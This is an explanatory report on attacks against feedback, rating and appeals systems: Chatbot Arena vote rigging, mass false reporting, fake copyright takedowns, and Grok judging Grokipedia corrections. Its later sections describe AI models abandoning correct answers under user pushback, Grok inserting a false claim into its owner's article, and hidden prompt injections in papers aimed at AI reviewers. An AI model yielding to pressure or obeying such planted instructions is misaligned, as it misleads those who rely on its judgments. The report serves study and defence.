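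| 129th to 125th (LLaMA 13B) | 381 | 24,000 |

The second number is much larger because the site chose almost evenly among well over a hundred models, so each appeared in only about one comparison in 65. Models near the bottom had fewer honest votes and were easier to move in the rankings.

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost $440 if the site had no defences, almost all of it for building the classifier. The actual cost would have been higher, because the site already had bot protection, limits on how much each user could do, and some detection of malicious users. After the researchers reported the problem in August 2024, the site's developers worked with them on further defences, including a login and reCAPTCHA, a test to keep out bots. The developers said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

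The best defences make each comparison more expensive. If the site limited each account to 100 comparisons, the attacker in the first row would need 450 accounts. Discounting prompts that somebody has already used would force the attacker to build a new classifier for every comparison, at about $2.20 each. The attack in the first row would then cost about $99,000, and the one in the second about $453,000. These defences would barely affect honest visitors, except those who ask a common question.

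Detecting dishonest voters by their choices works less well. Huang and colleagues compared each user's votes with the pattern expected of honest users. This caught attackers who voted at random when their target model wasn't in the comparison, but not those who followed the public leaderboard in those cases. They then tried publishing a slightly false leaderboard to detect anyone who copied it. Detection improved as they distorted the rankings more, but this also made the leaderboard less accurate.

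Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to change the target model's ranking without waiting for it to appear. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between any two models can affect the others. Suppose the attacker wants the target to overtake a rival that has often beaten model C. Voting against C whenever it appears lowers C's score, so the rival's wins over C count for less and the rival's score falls too.

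In their simulations, 20,000 false votes of this kind raised the target model by about ten places on average, compared with about four for an attacker who waited for the target to appear. The method still gained five or six places when the target never appeared in any of the new comparisons. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. These results assume ideal conditions, in which the attacker knew every model's identity. When the attacker had to guess, among 25 models, the average gain was three to five places. Min and colleagues emphasise that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a rank. That is plausible where neighbouring models have almost equal scores, but hundreds may not be enough at the top of the leaderboard, where the gaps may be wider.

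They also tested defences. Suspending users who repeatedly gave the same response removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who mostly abstained. Comparing votes with honest voting patterns caught the researchers' own method too, but when they mixed in about 20% honest votes, detection fell to 20% and the attacker kept more than 85% of the gain. They then tried discarding any vote against a strong favourite, but even at the strictest setting the target rose six or seven places. Such a rule also throws out honest votes that disagree with the existing ranking, so a model that has really improved would take longer to rise.

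Both studies used votes from January 2025 or earlier, and their numerical results depend on which models were on the leaderboard and how many votes each had. Regardless of those details, anyone who can recognise a model's answers can vote dishonestly, and defences can only limit how often they do so.

### Why a rank matters to what developers train for

The leaderboard affects training indirectly, by influencing developers. Huang and colleagues counted 157 models from more than 20 developers on the site, and report that all the major developers regard human votes as a highly valuable signal because the prompts come from real users. Min and colleagues note that a high rank also has substantial promotional value. The signal and the publicity both give developers a reason to train for what Arena voters like and to choose the version of a model that wins the most votes.

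Chatbot Arena voters are swayed partly by things that have little to do with quality, such as the length of an answer, so the site publishes a separate ranking that corrects for length. This ranking can also be manipulated. Min and colleagues' method raised the models it targeted by about four places on average on the corrected ranking, and one of them, Vicuna-7B, rose further there than on the original ranking.

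False votes could therefore affect a model without entering its training data. If false votes lower the ranking of a version that gives short, candid answers, its developer may conclude that users dislike candour and train the next version differently. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o shows that favourable comparisons can strongly influence such decisions, although those votes were honest. Developers who use several kinds of evaluation would be less exposed, since they could notice that the leaderboard disagreed with the rest.

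Developers are also best placed to rig the votes, because they can recognise their own model's answers more reliably than any outsider. They know its training data, can keep a record of its answers, and could add a hidden watermark to the text. Huang and colleagues therefore consider it far easier for a company to promote its own model than to push down a competitor's. Logins and per-account limits are a poor defence against a company with hundreds of employees, each with a real account. If employees disclosed their votes, the site could exclude them. Otherwise it would have to notice that a few hundred ordinary-looking users had unusually similar preferences.

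## Recorded attacks on reporting and rating tools in deployed systems

Spammers have been trying for years to retrain Gmail's spam filter through user reports. Gmail users can report a message as spam or as wrongly marked spam, and Google can use these reports to train the filter. Elie Bursztein, Google's anti-abuse lead, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

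Bursztein's account is good evidence that the attacks took place, since he worked on the filter's defences. But he didn't say whether any attempt let more spam through, how many reports each one involved, or how Google noticed. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a reputation system and other checks, so a shift in one of them may not change what reaches the inbox.

Unlike the simulated chatbot users in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, spammers both write the emails and label them. But a spammer who wants to reach millions of people must also email honest recipients, many of whom will report the message as spam. That may be why spammers submit so many reports of their own.

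### Shifting a filter and punishing a target

Bursztein calls the Gmail attacks "model skewing", in which attackers try to shift a classifier's boundary between good and bad so that their own material is classified as good. In "feedback weaponization", attackers use reports or ratings to make a system penalize someone else, such as a competitor or a person they want revenge on.

Bursztein's example is from 2017, when a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app on the Google and Apple app stores to push it down the rankings. Bursztein thought it one of the most egregious attempts that Google saw that year, but didn't say how far the app fell or whether either company removed the ratings.

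The campaign against CNN's app is a less clear case of manipulation than the Gmail attacks. The raters may all have been real people. If they were angry about CNN's journalism, the campaign resembles the Robinhood reviews that Google deleted in 2021. If they had never used the app, or each rated it from several accounts, their ratings were false or duplicated. Bursztein's account isn't detailed enough to tell.

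Bursztein describes "countless cases" in which attackers boosted someone else's legitimate content with fake engagement, either to cover their tracks or to get Google to penalise an innocent user. A company that automatically punishes whoever seems to benefit from fake ratings therefore gives attackers another way to harm innocent users, and Bursztein advised against letting feedback trigger penalties directly.

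### Networks that falsely report people

Most of the public record of mass reporting comes from Meta, which defines it as coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content "incorrectly taken down". Meta's disclosures therefore don't cover groups that report only their opponents but report them accurately.

Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues (2022) wrote in the *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* that Meta began developing a rule against mass reporting in early 2021. Meta already had rules against networks of people who hide their identities, but it had found that real people using their own accounts could also coordinate to do harm.

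In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam. According to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021), the network's members falsely reported activists and other public critics of the Vietnamese government, hoping to get them removed from Facebook. They submitted hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets, mainly from authentic and duplicate accounts.

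*Incident I00082*, an entry in a public catalogue of influence operations, quotes more of Meta's findings. Many members of the network also ran fake accounts posing as their targets. They changed the name and gender on a fake profile to match a particular activist, then reported the activist's real account as the impostor. Impersonation was among their most common complaints. Meta's automated systems detected and disabled some of the fake profiles. The network also advertised its services in its profiles, which suggests that at least some members did this for money.

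The impersonation trick doesn't depend much on the number of complaints. The person or program handling a complaint has to decide which of two similar profiles is real, so one convincing fake might do more than a thousand complaints without one. A limit on reports per account would not stop this trick.

Gleicher did not name an organiser. The Vietnamese government said the accounts Meta removed belonged to "anti-state" elements, but Radio Free Asia called this false in *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*. Outsiders cannot check Meta's description of the network, but the company has little obvious reason to invent it.

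Meta announced two more removals in 2022. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) described a network in Russia that repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for fictitious violations. Its roughly 200 accounts coordinated mainly in a cooking-themed Facebook group with about 50 members, according to Euronews (2022). Meta took the group down in March 2022.

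The other network, in Indonesia, was much larger, with about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages. Nimmo and colleagues say that its members made false reports of hate speech, impersonation, terrorism and bullying, mostly against people in the country's Wahhabi Muslim community. They replaced letters with numbers in posts about their targets to avoid detection. Some also copied a real person's profile and then reported the original, as the Vietnamese network did.

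Meta's investigators first handled these cases by hand, studying each network and deciding which accounts to remove while trying not to silence people who weren't involved. They then fed the tactics they found into the company's automated detection. This is a sensible way to deal with a new kind of abuse, but the first networks to try a tactic may operate for some time before anyone looks for it.

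Meta described all three networks as attempts to get people removed but did not say how many people the networks got removed, so the reports could have had no effect or silenced dozens of people for months.

### Twitter's private-media rule

The coordinated reports sent to Twitter in late 2021 are better evidence, because the company admitted that some of them worked. On November 30, Twitter began letting people request the removal of photos and videos of themselves that others had posted without permission. Good Morning America reported that the rule made exceptions for public events such as protests, for journalists' pictures and for material in the public interest.

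Within days, far-right activists were using Twitter's new policy against the people who track them. The Globe Post (2021) described a Telegram message that said things "now unexpectedly work more in our favor" because of the policy, and asked anyone with a Twitter account to report a list of people. The list had about 50 names, and the message had more than 10,000 views, according to The Independent. Kristofer Goldsmith, an extremism researcher who published a screenshot of the message, said the targets were journalists, anti-racist activists and anti-fascist researchers.

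Twitter confirmed that it had received "a significant amount" of coordinated and malicious reports, but gave no number. It also confirmed that its enforcement teams had made several errors, which it said it had corrected. It told the Washington Post that it had mistakenly suspended 12 journalists and anti-extremism researchers, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter Mistakenly Suspends Users as Extremists Abuse New Image Rules* (2021).

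Twitter blamed its staff rather than its software. Its reviewers had a large number of complaints to process under a rule only a few days old, and applying the rule's exceptions required some knowledge of who took a picture and why. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the abuse "completely predictable". Bursztein had made a similar point about Google in 2018, writing that attackers are very quick to probe new features.

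The figure of 12 probably understates the campaign's effect. Gwen Snyder, an organiser in Philadelphia, had her account blocked after somebody reported one of her posts. She didn't think she had broken any rule, but she deleted the post because an appeal would take too long and might fail. People who do this get their accounts back without the company finding an error.

### False copyright notices

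The best-documented attacks use copyright complaints. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, protects an online service from liability for material its users post if, among other conditions, the service quickly removes whatever a valid notice identifies. The sender must swear, under penalty of perjury, that they represent the copyright owner. A service risks losing its protection if it ignores a valid notice but usually loses very little by obeying a false one, so it has good reason to remove material before checking the claim.

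In November 2023 Google sued two men, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, who it believed lived in Vietnam. Google's *Complaint* (2023) accuses them of using at least 65 Google accounts to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, mostly belonging to rival sellers of printed T-shirts. Google also linked the men to notices against another half a million addresses, which it suspected were false too.

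The notices were crude. Their senders claimed at various times to represent Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and the Philadelphia Eagles. They objected in Musk's name to a T-shirt that read "Pharmacy Technician". They sometimes entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name.

Many of the notices worked anyway. Google uses software and human reviewers to check requests, and it acknowledged that a request with all the legally required elements will probably lead to removal. It receives requests against more than 600 million web addresses a year, so nobody can look closely at most of them. In the worst case Google described, the men targeted more than 35,000 of a large advertiser's addresses between August and December 2022. Before Google restored all the pages, the advertiser and the sellers on its site lost more than $5 million in revenue, much of it in the holiday season, and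 Google lost between $2 million and $3 million.

Google was less consistent about the total. In one place it said its system had temporarily removed "a significant number" of the targeted addresses, which seems the safer claim, and in another it wrote as though it had removed all 117,000.

In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave Google a default judgment on September 27, 2024, against two men who never appeared in court. A magistrate judge had turned down Google's first request for one. The court permanently barred the men from sending false notices to Google, creating Google accounts or using Google's products to harm others. Google had asked for damages in its complaint but sought no money when it requested the default judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*.

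A default judgment means that nobody contested Google's evidence. Google holds the accounts and the notices, so its description of what the senders did is probably reliable. Its identification of the senders is harder to check, and relied partly on a YouTube video about using fake complaints to get to the top of Google's results, which Google associated with one of Nguyen's accounts. It's also unclear how much an American injunction will deter two people in Vietnam, or anyone else. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* noted that Google has handled more than 9 billion takedown requests, and that though most are legitimate, scammers regularly try to game the process.

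In 2019, YouTube sued a man who had used false identities to file false complaints against people who made videos about the game Minecraft, then demanded payment to withdraw them. According to UBC's Allard School of Law, he settled for $25,000 and apologised to YouTube and its users.

### Paid removals and extortion

People now sell the removal of YouTube channels through copyright complaints, and some of their customers want to silence journalists. In mid-2026 YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, an independent news outlet in Georgia, after complaints against three of its videos, including one about a politician's wife and her Hermès handbags and another about judges under sanctions. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) describes how a Monitori reporter wrote to the email address on one complaint and pretended to be a customer. A man who called himself Singh and said he worked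 from India told her that his agency charged between $3,000 and $5,000. He also said that he had "terminated" Monitori's channel on behalf of another middleman and didn't know who the final client was.

YouTube had given Monitori the address that led to the man selling the service, so he or somebody close to him sent at least one of the complaints. As a seller, he had reason to exaggerate what he could do. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 per video. YouTube restored the channel without answering OCCRP's questions. A few days after YouTube acted, Facebook removed Monitori's page following another false copyright claim, then restored it when Monitori objected.

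Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, lost its Instagram page in a similar way and got it back after filing complaints. One of the people who claimed to own its reporting turned out to be a gamer in Pakistan, whose claim was on coverage of a presidential decree about elections.

Other attackers make money more simply, by charging their victims. An influencer named Murphy told ProPublica that a person known as OBN had caused him to lose an Instagram account that earned between $15,000 and $20,000 a month. In September 2026 the BBC reported on Olly, the owner of Lost in Time History, an Instagram account with more than 1.5 million followers that posts historical photographs. He had received dozens of copyright complaints since the start of the year, although he says he uses only pictures that are in the public domain or that he has permission to publish. Observator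 News' *O nouă metodă de fraudă pe Instagram. Creatorii riscă să-și piardă conturile*, a Romanian summary of the BBC's report, says that the complainants typically moved the conversation to Telegram and asked for a few hundred dollars.

Olly paid a blackmailer $50 to get his Instagram account back quickly, because he thought disputing the decision with Meta could take weeks and cost him thousands of dollars in lost income. But more complaints soon arrived, according to Sözcü's *Instagram'da yeni dolandırıcılık yöntemi*. The scam relies on what The News International's *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (2026) describes as an automated system that penalises users after repeated complaints against them. It can work even if Meta eventually rejects the complaints, as long as the victim can't afford to wait that long.

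Creators in India have taken similar accusations to the Delhi High Court. They allege that blackmailers edit an old Facebook post to include a creator's new video. The post keeps its original date, so the blackmailer appears to have published the video first. According to one petition, reported in The Indian Express' *‘Copyright strikes used to extort creators’*, Meta's automated copyright tool relies on the false date and accepts the complaint. As in the Vietnamese impersonation reports, the attacker has forged the evidence that a reviewer would use to settle the dispute.

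On July 7, 2026, the petitioner, Nitin Joshi, published a video about the alleged scam. Meta blocked it worldwide the next day, after a copyright complaint from someone using the name Nayon Mia. The petition cites nearly 40 other creators with similar stories.

In a case brought by another creator, Neeraj Joshi, the court ordered Meta on July 9 to investigate his allegations and hand over subscriber details and login records that could identify the complainants. In a third case, Meta promised not to remove Pushkar Raj Thakur's videos over copyright complaints before the next hearing and agreed to restore those it had already removed. According to Mint's *Why Facebook's copyright system is under scrutiny in Delhi HC*, these were interim orders and the court had not ruled on the allegations. In September, Meta told the court that it had also restored two videos by the comedian Pulkit Mani,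 as reported in LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Issues Summons On Stand-Up Comedian Pulkit Mani's Suit* (2026).

Meta's lawyers conceded in court that any system will have "rogue players" and that its automated copyright tools were "not a perfect mechanism", according to Outlook Business' *Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta Over Copyright Extortion Plea*. They also argued that third parties were at fault, and that only five to seven cases had come to court because victims negotiate with the blackmailers instead of using Meta's complaints process. Meta hasn't confirmed how the abuse works or how many of the 40 creators it affected.

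### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an older and more famous case, but a weaker example of manipulated feedback. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, said some users had coordinated an attack that exploited a vulnerability the company hadn't anticipated.

Some of the worst messages appeared because users told Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. Users were also writing prompts, not rating Tay's answers, and Microsoft didn't publish enough about the system to show how much one person's messages changed what Tay said to others. The episode does show that strangers will organise to corrupt a public chatbot within hours if they find it funny.

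### Why successful attacks are hard to see

The cases differ both in who confirmed the attack and in whether anyone has shown that it worked.

| Case | Who confirmed the manipulation | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Google's anti-abuse lead | None published |
| CNN's app, 2017 | Google's anti-abuse lead | None published |
| Vietnam, Russia and Indonesia, 2021–22 | Meta | None published |
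| Twitter's private-media rule, 2021 | Twitter | Twitter admitted 12 wrongful suspensions |
| T-shirt sellers in Google's results | Google, in a lawsuit that nobody contested | Google removed many pages and estimated the losses |
| Monitori, 2026 | A man who said he had done it | YouTube removed the channel, then restored it |
| Delhi petitions, 2026 | Only the targets, though Meta accepts that such abuse happens | Meta removed videos and later restored some |
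| Lost in Time History, 2026 | Only the target | Instagram temporarily suspended the account |

Companies have little reason to publish evidence that an attack worked. Meta looks vigilant when it announces that it has removed a network of false reporters, but it would be embarrassing to list the people it wrongly banned because of the false reports. Google's lawsuit is an exception. The DMCA lets a service claim damages if it removed material because of a false notice, so Google had to say that this had happened.

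Successful skewing is the hardest attack to notice because it has no particular victim. A spam filter that lets through slightly more spam annoys everyone a little and seems to be making ordinary mistakes. If engineers measure the filter against users' reports, the false reports will also make the results look better than they are.

People who lose an account usually can't tell why. For months, tens of thousands of Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual abuse, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Nearly all the American users who contacted CBS News faced the same accusation, which fits a faulty detection system better than thousands of separate attacks, though some users may have been victims of mass reporting.

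The suspension of an American protest movement's account shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether mass reporting caused a takedown. On October 17, 2026, Instagram took down the No Kings Coalition's account for about 90 minutes while the group was holding nearly 3,000 demonstrations against President Trump, just when its opponents would have had the most to gain from mass reporting. Meta first said that unusually fast posting, sharing or commenting had set off its automated security. The next day it blamed a tool using Anthropic's Claude, saying the tool had been reading profiles and posts at about four times the normal rate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*. The Straits Times' *Meta apologises for ‘No Kings’ Instagram blackout as organisers demand answers* reported the organisers' reply that the explanation "still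 doesn't add up". Nothing public points to false reports, and Meta's explanation may well be right, but outsiders can't check it because only Meta has the logs.

Copyright complaints are easier to trace than other kinds of reports. YouTube and Facebook gave Monitori names and email addresses for the people who had complained. Google warns people who use its form that it may send a copy of their notice to Lumen, a public archive. This may be why copyright cases are so prominent among the known attacks of 2026, even if other kinds of false reporting are just as common.

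Alberto Fittarelli, who helped lead Meta's early work on mass reporting and is now at Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, told OCCRP that copyright abuse is "virtually invisible" to users who aren't its targets. By contrast, anyone can read fake comments.

The known cases probably also overrepresent careless attackers. An attacker who types "TESTTT" as a company name is easier to catch than one who invents a plausible name, yet Google still needed months to restore the worst-hit seller's pages. The networks that Meta found in Vietnam and Indonesia took more care to hide, but a smaller group that sent believable complaints from long-established accounts might never attract an investigation.

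Such accounts are available in bulk. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell once they had aged. Old accounts look more trustworthy than new ones, and some defences depend on age, such as X's six-month minimum for people who rate notes. Meta doesn't say what the buyers would have used the accounts for. It organised the report around five kinds of threat, including fraud, terrorism and covert influence campaigns, and mass reporting no longer has its own section. Meta's defences may have made mass reporting rare, or the company may now publish less about it.

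## Appeals and corrections judged by AI models

Some companies now have a language model read a complaint or proposed correction and decide whether to accept it. The model can consider explanations that fixed rules don't cover, but its decision can also depend on how somebody words the request. It reads the submission together with its operator's instructions and doesn't reliably keep the two apart, so it may follow instructions written into the submission. Writing a submission takes a person some effort, which limits how many they send, but AI can write submissions too, which removes most of that limit.

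### How Grok judges corrections to Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's chatbot Grok writes the articles, which numbered about 885,000 at launch and more than 6 million by August 2026. Readers can't edit the articles directly, but they can suggest a change by highlighting a passage and describing the change in a form, where they can also add new text and sources (Hart, 2025, *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*). Grok approves or rejects the suggestion and gives its reasons in a log attached to the article.

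These decisions can affect people who never visit Grokipedia. The search-marketing company Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in other AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026), *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. Wikipedia had far more, at about 25 million.

The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, analysed the suggestions and Grok's decisions. Grok accepted 70% of the changes people suggested and about two-thirds of its own, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). By then Grok was submitting more than three-quarters of all suggestions. In one case it proposed adding that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected its own proposal as a passing social-media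 story. In the first few months after the launch, the median wait for a decision was about three minutes.

A 70% acceptance rate isn't obviously too high. Reviewers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, accepted 84% of 3.9 million suggested edits, according to *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026). Neither rate measures how many of the accepted changes were accurate.

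DiResta and Robertson later examined 34,519 Grokipedia pages with 225,496 suggested changes. Two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had submitted 57.8% of the suggestions. About 97% of all suggestions were tagged as factual updates, and Grok approved 76.5% of those before it stopped making decisions in April. DiResta and Robertson conclude that junk wasn't overwhelming the system. That seems right about volume, but an attempt to insert a false fact could also be tagged as a factual update.

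### What it takes to persuade Grok

In January 2026 Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, wrote on his blog that Grokipedia's article about him described news stories that didn't exist and events that never happened. A reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont, who had already submitted more than 100 suggestions to Grokipedia, offered to get the article corrected. She asked Grok to read the blog post, confirm its claims and fix the errors.

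Grok refused on the grounds that the request was too vague, that it went beyond the heading Belmont had highlighted, and that Savage had published the blog himself and might want to remove criticism. In *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, Savage (2026) calls this reasonable as a general policy. But it is a hard test for someone challenging a fabricated event, because independent sources rarely state that an event never took place.

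Belmont's second request challenged a single claim in the article, that a critic had accused Savage on August 4, 2020 of quoting selectively from the plea agreement of Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer. At Savage's suggestion, she added a Justice Department press release showing that the agreement dated from August 19, so nobody could have quoted from it earlier. Grok deleted the claim. It also described the blog post as reliable because it came from the subject of the article, though it had earlier given that as one reason to distrust the post. Savage later got Grok to fix or remove most of the other false claims.

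The outcome was correct, and the request that worked was better than the one that failed, so the model was partly responding to evidence. Belmont changed the scope and the sources at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. Grok's reversal on the blog post is more worrying. If Grok's view of a source depends on its context, someone trying to remove true criticism could look for a context in which Grok accepts a weak source.

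Hart found a more direct sign that wording affects Grok's decisions in the log for Musk's own article. One user asked Grok to check a quotation that linked the fall of Rome to low birth rates, and Grok rejected this as unnecessary. Grok accepted a similar request in different words and added the kind of information it had just turned down. This is only one pair of requests, and chance variation between answers could also explain the difference. However, Grok had rejected all the repeated requests Hart found to understate the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

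Grok also has little information about who is asking. Wikipedia's rules bar people from editing their own biographies, and its editors can look at a contributor's history. Savage's interest in his article was visible only because his name was on the blog. An open channel of this kind mostly helps people who are willing to argue. The journalist Bill Adair found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Another article mixed his life with that of a baseball player of the same name (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

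### Who controls the outcome

Persuading Grok helps only while xAI keeps the system running. Grok stopped making decisions after April 24, 2026, and xAI didn't announce this. Grok approved twelve suggestions for the article about ChatGPT that day and none afterwards. DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes in their text.

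A count of suggestions on a set of Grokipedia pages found 13,002 still in review. After April, people submitted only about 216 a week on these pages, or roughly 3,000 by the end of July, so most of the backlog had probably been waiting since before the freeze. Grokipedia resumed updating in late September, according to Adair.

The log was unreliable even before this. xAI appears to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia on March 14, removing many of the passages that users had highlighted. The software then changed the status of suggestions that Grok had accepted to "rejected". In the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved changes now appear as rejected, although the text seems to include them. Anyone searching this log for successful manipulation would count some successes as failures. A public feed of edits, which the Tow Center had used for its counts, also disappeared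 between January and March.

xAI has the most influence over the articles, because it runs the model that writes them, submits most of the suggestions and judges the rest. On January 31, a day after the release of a new batch of files on Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him. They had mentioned him several times. This doesn't show that Musk or anyone at xAI asked for the change, and a model that draws on trending posts could have made the error unaided. Outsiders can't tell which, since much of the process is hidden.

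One contributor's account suggests that staff sometimes step in. Len Ber, who had used AI to help write suggested edits on subjects such as Havana syndrome, complained publicly in March 2026 that the edits were stuck in review. Ber (2026), in *Grokipedia Reverts on Its Promise of No Human Moderation?*, reports that xAI sent a message the next morning and that all the edits had gone through overnight. Ber is an interested party, and blamed a secret human moderation team based partly on Grok's output, which is poor evidence of how xAI runs its site. If the rest of the account is accurate, complaining publicly was more effective than arguing with the model.

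Activity among ordinary contributors is also very uneven. Thirteen users submitted 42.6% of all human requests, or nearly 40,000, and the most active made more than 8,000 across 4,000 pages. More than half of the contributors suggested only one change. DiResta and Robertson describe the most active users as people who had put great effort into improving the site, and present no evidence that they worked together or made false claims. The log includes spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles. Nobody appears to have documented a coordinated group capturing Grokipedia, but the log is so unstable that a careful group might escape notice.

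### Whether models give way to pushback

Experiments can measure what the Grokipedia cases only suggest, because the researchers know the right answer. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions from five public collections, on subjects including logic and medicine. They kept the questions on which a model disagreed with another model, and the first model was right on about half of these. Then they showed the first model the other's answer in several ways.

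In the judge version, the model saw both answers side by side and picked the one it judged better. In the other versions, the rival answer came as a user's reply. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that models abandoned.

| Model | Both answers side by side | Reply with full reasoning | Reply with only the answer, neutrally worded | "The answer should be C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13 | 24 | 10 | 47 |
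| DeepSeek V3 | 22 | 28 | 3 | 70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 27 | 3 | 61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43 | 80 | 35 | 98 |
| Average of all eight | 31 | 45 | 16 | 76 |

Seven of the eight models gave up more correct answers when the other model's reasoning came from a user than when they judged the two answers together. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. The last column is the most striking because the user offers no argument. Some of this may be obedience, which is no better in an appeals judge than believing the user. A model could take "The answer should be C" as an instruction, whereas the neutral version asked it to weigh the answer against its earlier analysis.

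The models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones under every wording. Kim and Khashabi measure how much a method helps by subtracting the second rate from the first. The difference was about 25 percentage points for the side-by-side comparison, 21 for full reasoning and 17 for the bare assertion. In a sample of 319 exchanges, the replies that changed a model's answer also tended to contain better reasoning than those that didn't, as scored by another AI model. The researchers advise users who want to correct a model to open a new session and ask it to compare the two answers. A company could do the same with appeals by giving the original decision and the objection to a model that hasn't already endorsed either.

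These numbers come from scripted users and models now several generations old. The weaker models also faced answers from stronger ones more often, which may have inflated their rates.

An earlier test, SycEval (Fanous and colleagues, 2025), used mathematics and medical questions. After a model answered, another AI system challenged the answer at four levels of strength, starting with a plain contradiction, then adding a claim of expertise, a justification and finally a made-up citation. *PARROT* (2025) reports that models in SycEval changed their answers in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right.

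*FIGS* (2026) objects that SycEval puts justified and unjustified changes of answer under one label. Appeals are meant to turn wrong decisions into right ones, so the 58% should not be read as the rate at which a judge would be fooled. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reuses the test, explains that the AI writing the rebuttals invents support for true answers as well as false ones, so a model that switched to the right answer may have relied on a citation that doesn't exist.

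SycEval also found that a rebuttal had more effect when the user put it in the same message as the question than when it followed the model's first answer. This seems to conflict with the advice to start a new session, but the difference is probably that Kim and Khashabi's judge was given both sides, while SycEval's single message contained only the rebuttal. An appeal form that passes on the user's argument without the reasons for the original decision would resemble SycEval's setup, the weaker of the two.

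Models still differ in newer tests. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) measured how readily models flattered people who described conflicts at home or at work. Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored moderate to high, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently scored lowest. Flattering someone is different from giving way to their argument, so this doesn't establish that Grok is a poor judge of corrections. But the differences suggest that a company can't assume its own model behaves like one tested by someone else.

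### Hidden instructions and machine-written submissions

In July 2025 the news magazine Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Journals and conferences ask other scientists to review papers before publication, and some of those scientists had started to pass the work to chatbots. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. The hidden text was usually white or microscopic so that human readers wouldn't see it. Some instructions only requested a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation.

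The technique, known as indirect prompt injection, works because a model receives the paper and the reviewer's request as one stream of text, so a sentence in the paper addressed to the reviewer can act as part of the request.

One defence of the practice was that the text was a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. The study rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors, when a neutral instruction could have trapped reviewers just as well. Some authors may have copied the trick without much thought. As of July 7, 2025, the study had found no such text in published, peer-reviewed papers. It considers its total of 18 cases an undercount.

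The discovery shows that people tried this, but not that it got any paper accepted. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of this research, reports experiments in which hidden instructions raised scores and reduced the number of weaknesses listed by several AI review systems. Some of the models tested were still highly vulnerable, while others resisted much better. A company can also look for hidden text by comparing what the model reads with what a person sees on the page.

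Rewording is harder to defend against because it leaves nothing to detect. The same overview cites work in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Honest authors also polish their writing, so a rule against it would be unreasonable. The effect probably carries over to appeals, where it would favour people who write well or have a good chatbot.

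There seems to be no public record of hidden instructions in an appeal, but appeals resemble research papers in that an interested party supplies the text on which the model bases its judgment. The risk is greater if the model also follows links, as Grok did with Savage's blog, because the party may control those pages too.

There is less evidence on machine-written appeals. Ber's AI-assisted suggestions to Grokipedia are one example, but they came from a single person with an evident interest in the subject. The overview also describes the BadScientist experiment, in which AI agents wrote papers without doing any real experiments and AI reviewers still assessed some of them favourably. This shows that a model can write something false that another model approves, but not that anyone is doing this to appeals systems in bulk.

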